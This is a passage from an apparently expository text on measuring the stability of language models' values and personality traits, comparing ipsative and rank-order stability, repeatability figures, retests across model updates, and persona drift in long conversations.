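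Recording only the model's most likely answer can also exaggerate change. Suppose a different opening conversation moves seven percentage points of probability from answer 4 to answer 5, leaving 4 at 31% and 5 at 32%. The mean rises by only 0.07, but the recorded answer rises by a whole point. A researcher studying a disposition should compare the probabilities, or the averages of many sampled runs.

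### Two kinds of stability

Kovač and colleagues measured ipsative and rank-order stability in 21 models from six families, all from January 2024 or earlier. They gave each model the PVQ after conversations on the five topics, such as chess and jokes, and compared every pair of topics. To measure ipsative stability, they used no persona and correlated the order of the ten values after one conversation with the order after another. They used personas to measure rank-order stability, which is how well respondents keep their order on a value. They ranked the characters on each value after each conversation, correlated the rankings, and averaged the results over the ten values.

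For comparison, they took human figures from two studies, one of children followed from age 10 to 12 and one of adults followed from 20 to 28:

| | Ipsative stability | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.84 | 0.43 (Tolkien characters), 0.50 (real people) |
| Qwen-72B | 0.73 | 0.24 (Tolkien characters), 0.46 (real people) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.48 | 0.28 (Tolkien characters) |
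| People, age 10 to 12 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| People, age 20 to 28 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The models' ipsative figures come from runs without a persona. Mixtral was the most stable model on both measures. No model reached the human level of rank-order stability, even though the people were retested after years and the models only after a change of topic.

Either coefficient can be high while the other is low. Suppose that all the characters put benevolence above power after every conversation, but that Gandalf is slightly more benevolent than Frodo after a chat about chess and slightly less after a joke. Ipsative stability is high and rank-order stability is low. If a conversation instead raised everyone's power score by two points, the characters could keep their order on power while each of them changed priorities, so rank-order stability would be high and ipsative stability low. Claiming that the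 default assistant has settled values requires ipsative stability. Claiming that a model can simulate a population also requires rank-order stability, because if the characters' order on a value keeps changing, researchers can't tell which characters hold it more strongly.

An ipsative correlation of 0.84 does not by itself show that a profile belongs to a particular assistant. Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported in 2001 that people in most countries put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' profiles tend to correlate. A researcher would have to compare the 0.84 with the correlation between different assistants' profiles.

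The rank-order figures may understate stability for another reason. Kovač and colleagues shuffled the answer options at random and compared only different topics, so their coefficients mix the effect of the topic with the effect of the shuffling. If repeating the same conversation with newly shuffled options had produced a correlation of only 0.6, then 0.43 between topics would correspond to about 0.72 without that noise. Human figures also contain measurement error, but not necessarily as much.

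### Longer conversations and the default profile

Kovač and colleagues also tested Mixtral in longer conversations. When it played Tolkien characters, its rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after 3 messages to about 0.16 after 35, then levelled off. Its ipsative stability hardly changed with conversation length, with or without a persona. So each character still ranked the values in much the same way whatever the topic, but the order of the characters on each value became less consistent across topics.

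The researchers suspected that the characters were becoming more alike. They compared each character's profile with the one Mixtral gave with no persona and no conversation, and found that the characters' profiles moved towards that profile as the conversations lengthened. This would lower rank-order stability even if no character became more erratic. If the variance between the four personas in the worked example shrank from 2.5 to 0.25 while each persona's runs varied as much as before, the retest correlation would fall from 0.83 to 0.33.

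This is some of the better evidence for a default respondent in a value survey, because the profile Mixtral shows without a persona also appears to influence the characters it plays. However, the evidence comes from one old model, and a defender of the population view can reply that the model is just giving less weight to an instruction from 40 messages earlier.

Every post-trained model had higher ipsative stability than its base version, and the largest LLaMA-2 rose from 0.17 to 0.47. One would expect this if post-training gives a model a character of its own. Rank-order stability did not consistently improve, and Kovač and colleagues suggest that training against unwanted behaviour makes models worse at playing villains.

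They also had the personas make choices. The Tolkien characters decided how many coins to give a beggar and whether to return a lost bag of gold, while the personas based on real people planned how much time to spend on religion. The highest rank-order stability was 0.31 for the coins, 0.16 for the bag and 0.68 for religion. In the most stable models, characters with higher benevolence scores tended to give more, but the correlation stayed below 0.3.

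Unstable measures limit how strongly values and donations can correlate. If two measures have unrelated errors, the correlation between them can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.43 for values and 0.31 for donations, the limit is about 0.37. The true limit could be higher, because Kovač and colleagues matched values and donations from conversations on the same topic, which may have shifted both together. Still, the weak link between values and donations may be due as much to instability as to the questionnaire's failure to predict behaviour.

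### What a repeatability of 0.997 measures

Asseri and Asseri report a much higher figure for JEV, the model that returns probabilities instead of text. They sent each of 1,200 prompts 30 times and got an intraclass correlation of 0.997. The units in this correlation are prompts, each combining one item, one language, and at most one persona.

Some items get more agreement than others from most people, real or simulated. These differences between items count as variance between units and raise the coefficient. A model that ignored the personas could reach a similar figure, because its answers would still differ across the 24 items.

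The size of the noise is more informative than the correlation, which also depends on how much the answers vary between prompts. On a five-point scale, JEV's expected answer to a given prompt had a standard deviation of about 0.03 points across calls. Together with a correlation of 0.997, this implies a standard deviation between prompts of a little over half a point. If personas' answers to a single item had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, the same noise would give an intraclass correlation of 0.92. If their standard deviation were 0.03 points, the correlation would be 0.5.

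JEV's score is also a mean calculated from its probabilities, so it doesn't depend on a randomly drawn answer. Even so, in the main format the most probable option changed at least once in 30 calls for 15% of the prompts, presumably where two options were nearly tied. All the calls went to one version of JEV over two days, so the test-retest figure shows that the software is highly repeatable under a fixed prompt. It doesn't show that JEV's profile stays the same when the request changes, and its default profile did change when the researchers changed the format.

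### Retests over weeks and months

The interval matters in a human retest because people can change between tests. If the company has changed neither the language model nor the software around it, a retest after six months is the same experiment as a retest after six seconds, because the model's weights stay the same. Retesting a model over time therefore mostly measures the effect of the company's changes.

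Huang, Jiao and colleagues ran such a test in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023). (They are a different team from the Huang, Wu and Wang who estimate how many people a model is worth.) They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a 44-item questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024. OpenAI replaced one version of the model with another during that period.

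For each trait, the researchers tested whether the highest and lowest of these scores differed from the average. Nine of the ten differences were not statistically significant, and they conclude that the update caused no variation. But the tenth was significant, as agreeableness reached 4.37 against an average of 4.20. A non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two scores are equal, particularly in a small sample.

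The scores themselves are better evidence of stability. No trait's highest or lowest score was more than 0.17 points from its average on a five-point scale. Extraversion always ranked fourth among the five traits and neuroticism always ranked fifth. GPT-3.5 therefore showed little absolute change, and its ipsative stability was good as far as the scores show.

Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023), in *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, object that earlier studies of this kind calculated no coefficient of temporal stability, so nobody can judge them by psychometric standards. But the usual retest correlation is calculated across respondents, so it doesn't exist for one model and one trait. Their own study, since expanded to seven models, compares each model's answers to the same items on two occasions. Its units are therefore the items, as JEV's were the prompts.

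The researchers found that agreement varied by model, questionnaire and trait. It was higher for Llama 3 and GPT-4o than for GPT-4 and Gemini, though newer models have since replaced all four. The two administrations were only a short time apart and used identical prompts and settings, so the disagreement probably reflects random sampling more than change over time. The result is a good reason not to trust a single administration, but it provides little evidence about stability over months.

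*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) uses human retest reliability as its benchmark and concludes that models are less stable than people. Lin cites retest correlations of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for a well-validated personality questionnaire. This benchmark is hard to apply because those correlations depend on how much people differ from one another, and a model tested alone has no such differences to compare its fluctuations with.

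### When 0.3 counts as unstable

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion than Huang, Jiao and colleagues. They gave models two personality questionnaires in 250 random orders at temperature 0, asking one question at a time and keeping earlier answers in the context. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on five-point scales. The researchers suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour.

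Huang, Jiao and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 in GPT-3.5's trait scores across 2,500 combinations of instructions, wording, language, answer labels and answer order, and called its reliability satisfactory. Tosato and colleagues measured single questions and changed only the question order. If each question had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the errors were independent, a trait score averaging nine questions would have a standard deviation of only 0.1.

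The two teams also judge similar numbers by different standards. Huang, Jiao and colleagues compare the model's spread with the spread among people, which is 0.7 to 0.9. This standard is generous, because one person answering repeatedly would also vary less than a group does. Tosato and colleagues treat any variation from reordering as a fault. In the human retest that Ahn and colleagues analysed, noise made up 38.8% of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean. If people's answers to an item have a standard deviation of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.6. A spread of 0.3 is modest by comparison, though people had four weeks to change their minds, while the models were only given the questions in a new order.

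Lin defines test-retest reliability as agreement between answers when the prompt, model version and settings stay the same, and parallel-forms reliability as agreement between answers to equivalent versions of a prompt. Reordering the questions tests parallel-forms reliability. A model can have perfect test-retest reliability at temperature 0 and still answer inconsistently when the questions are reordered, as many of these models did.

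The most surprising result in Tosato and colleagues' study is that models' answers varied more between runs when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. They tested this at temperature 0.6 on models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In most of the models they checked, reasoning also made the model more certain of its final answer. Different runs produced different justifications, which led to different answers. A model's confidence within one run is therefore a poor guide to what it will say in another.

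### Retests from 2026

Newer studies mostly find that a model gives similar answers when the same prompt is repeated, but different answers when the context changes. *PTCBENCH* (2026) found stable personality scores over five neutral trials, then tested the models in six described locations and six events. Single models' scores shifted within limits. In AutoGen, a framework that lets several instances of a model work together, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several locations, which the neutral trials alone would not have revealed.

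*Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave six models patient descriptions and a standard eating disorder questionnaire. In 30% of the combinations of item and condition, all 50 runs produced the same score. But over nine exchanges of neutral conversation, scores rose for four of the five models tested. The simulated patients also scored higher than published cases, so the repeated answers were consistently wrong.

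The most important of these results for value surveys comes from *Stable Personas* (2026), which measured simulated people during long conversations using both questionnaires the personas filled in and observers' ratings. Between the 6th and the 18th turn, the personas' questionnaire scores rose by at most 0.2 points on average. Observers' ratings fell by 2.7 to 4 points for the strongly drawn personas and by 1.3 to 3.3 for the moderate ones, depending on how the prompt described them. The two scales may not be directly comparable, but the personas kept describing themselves in the same way while showing less and less of the character in conversation.

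This supports the suspicion that a questionnaire can miss drift. A direct question about the persona may prompt the model to follow the persona's description for one answer, after which it returns to its usual manner. If so, a stable questionnaire score would show that the description is still in the context, but not that the model still behaves like the persona in the rest of the conversation.

### Whether an updated model is the same respondent

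A woman surveyed at 20 and again at 28 is the same respondent, even if her values have changed, because she has lived one continuous life. When a company updates a language model, it changes the weights but keeps the name. Whether a survey after the update is a retest depends on what the researcher counts as the respondent. If the respondent is the weights, the update creates a new one, and the researcher is comparing two systems. If it is the assistant character, the respondent might survive the update, much as a character in a play can survive a change of actor.

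Similar scores can't prove that a model is still the same respondent after an update. GPT-3.5 scored much the same before and after its update, but Shao and colleagues found nearly identical profiles in Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are separate models. Different scores don't prove that a model has become a different respondent, since a person's scores can change too. A researcher can establish whether two versions are more alike than two unrelated models are, but only if her study includes unrelated models.

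The researcher also needs to know when the model was updated. Lin warns that a company may change a model without announcement between two waves of a study, and that evidence of reliability does not carry over to a new version. Asseri and Asseri guarded against this by requesting a specific version of JEV by number and checking for that number in every response. A stronger design would test the old and new versions on the same day with the same prompts, so that only the version differs. If the researcher tested ten model lines before and after an update, she could also calculate a proper rank-order correlation, with each line as a respondent.

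A company that wants to know whether its customers will get the same assistant next month can reasonably treat the whole service as the respondent, in which case the retest also measures the effect of any update. If the claim is about one particular set of weights, the new version is a separate respondent and belongs in a new row of the table. The old version cannot be retested once the company withdraws it.
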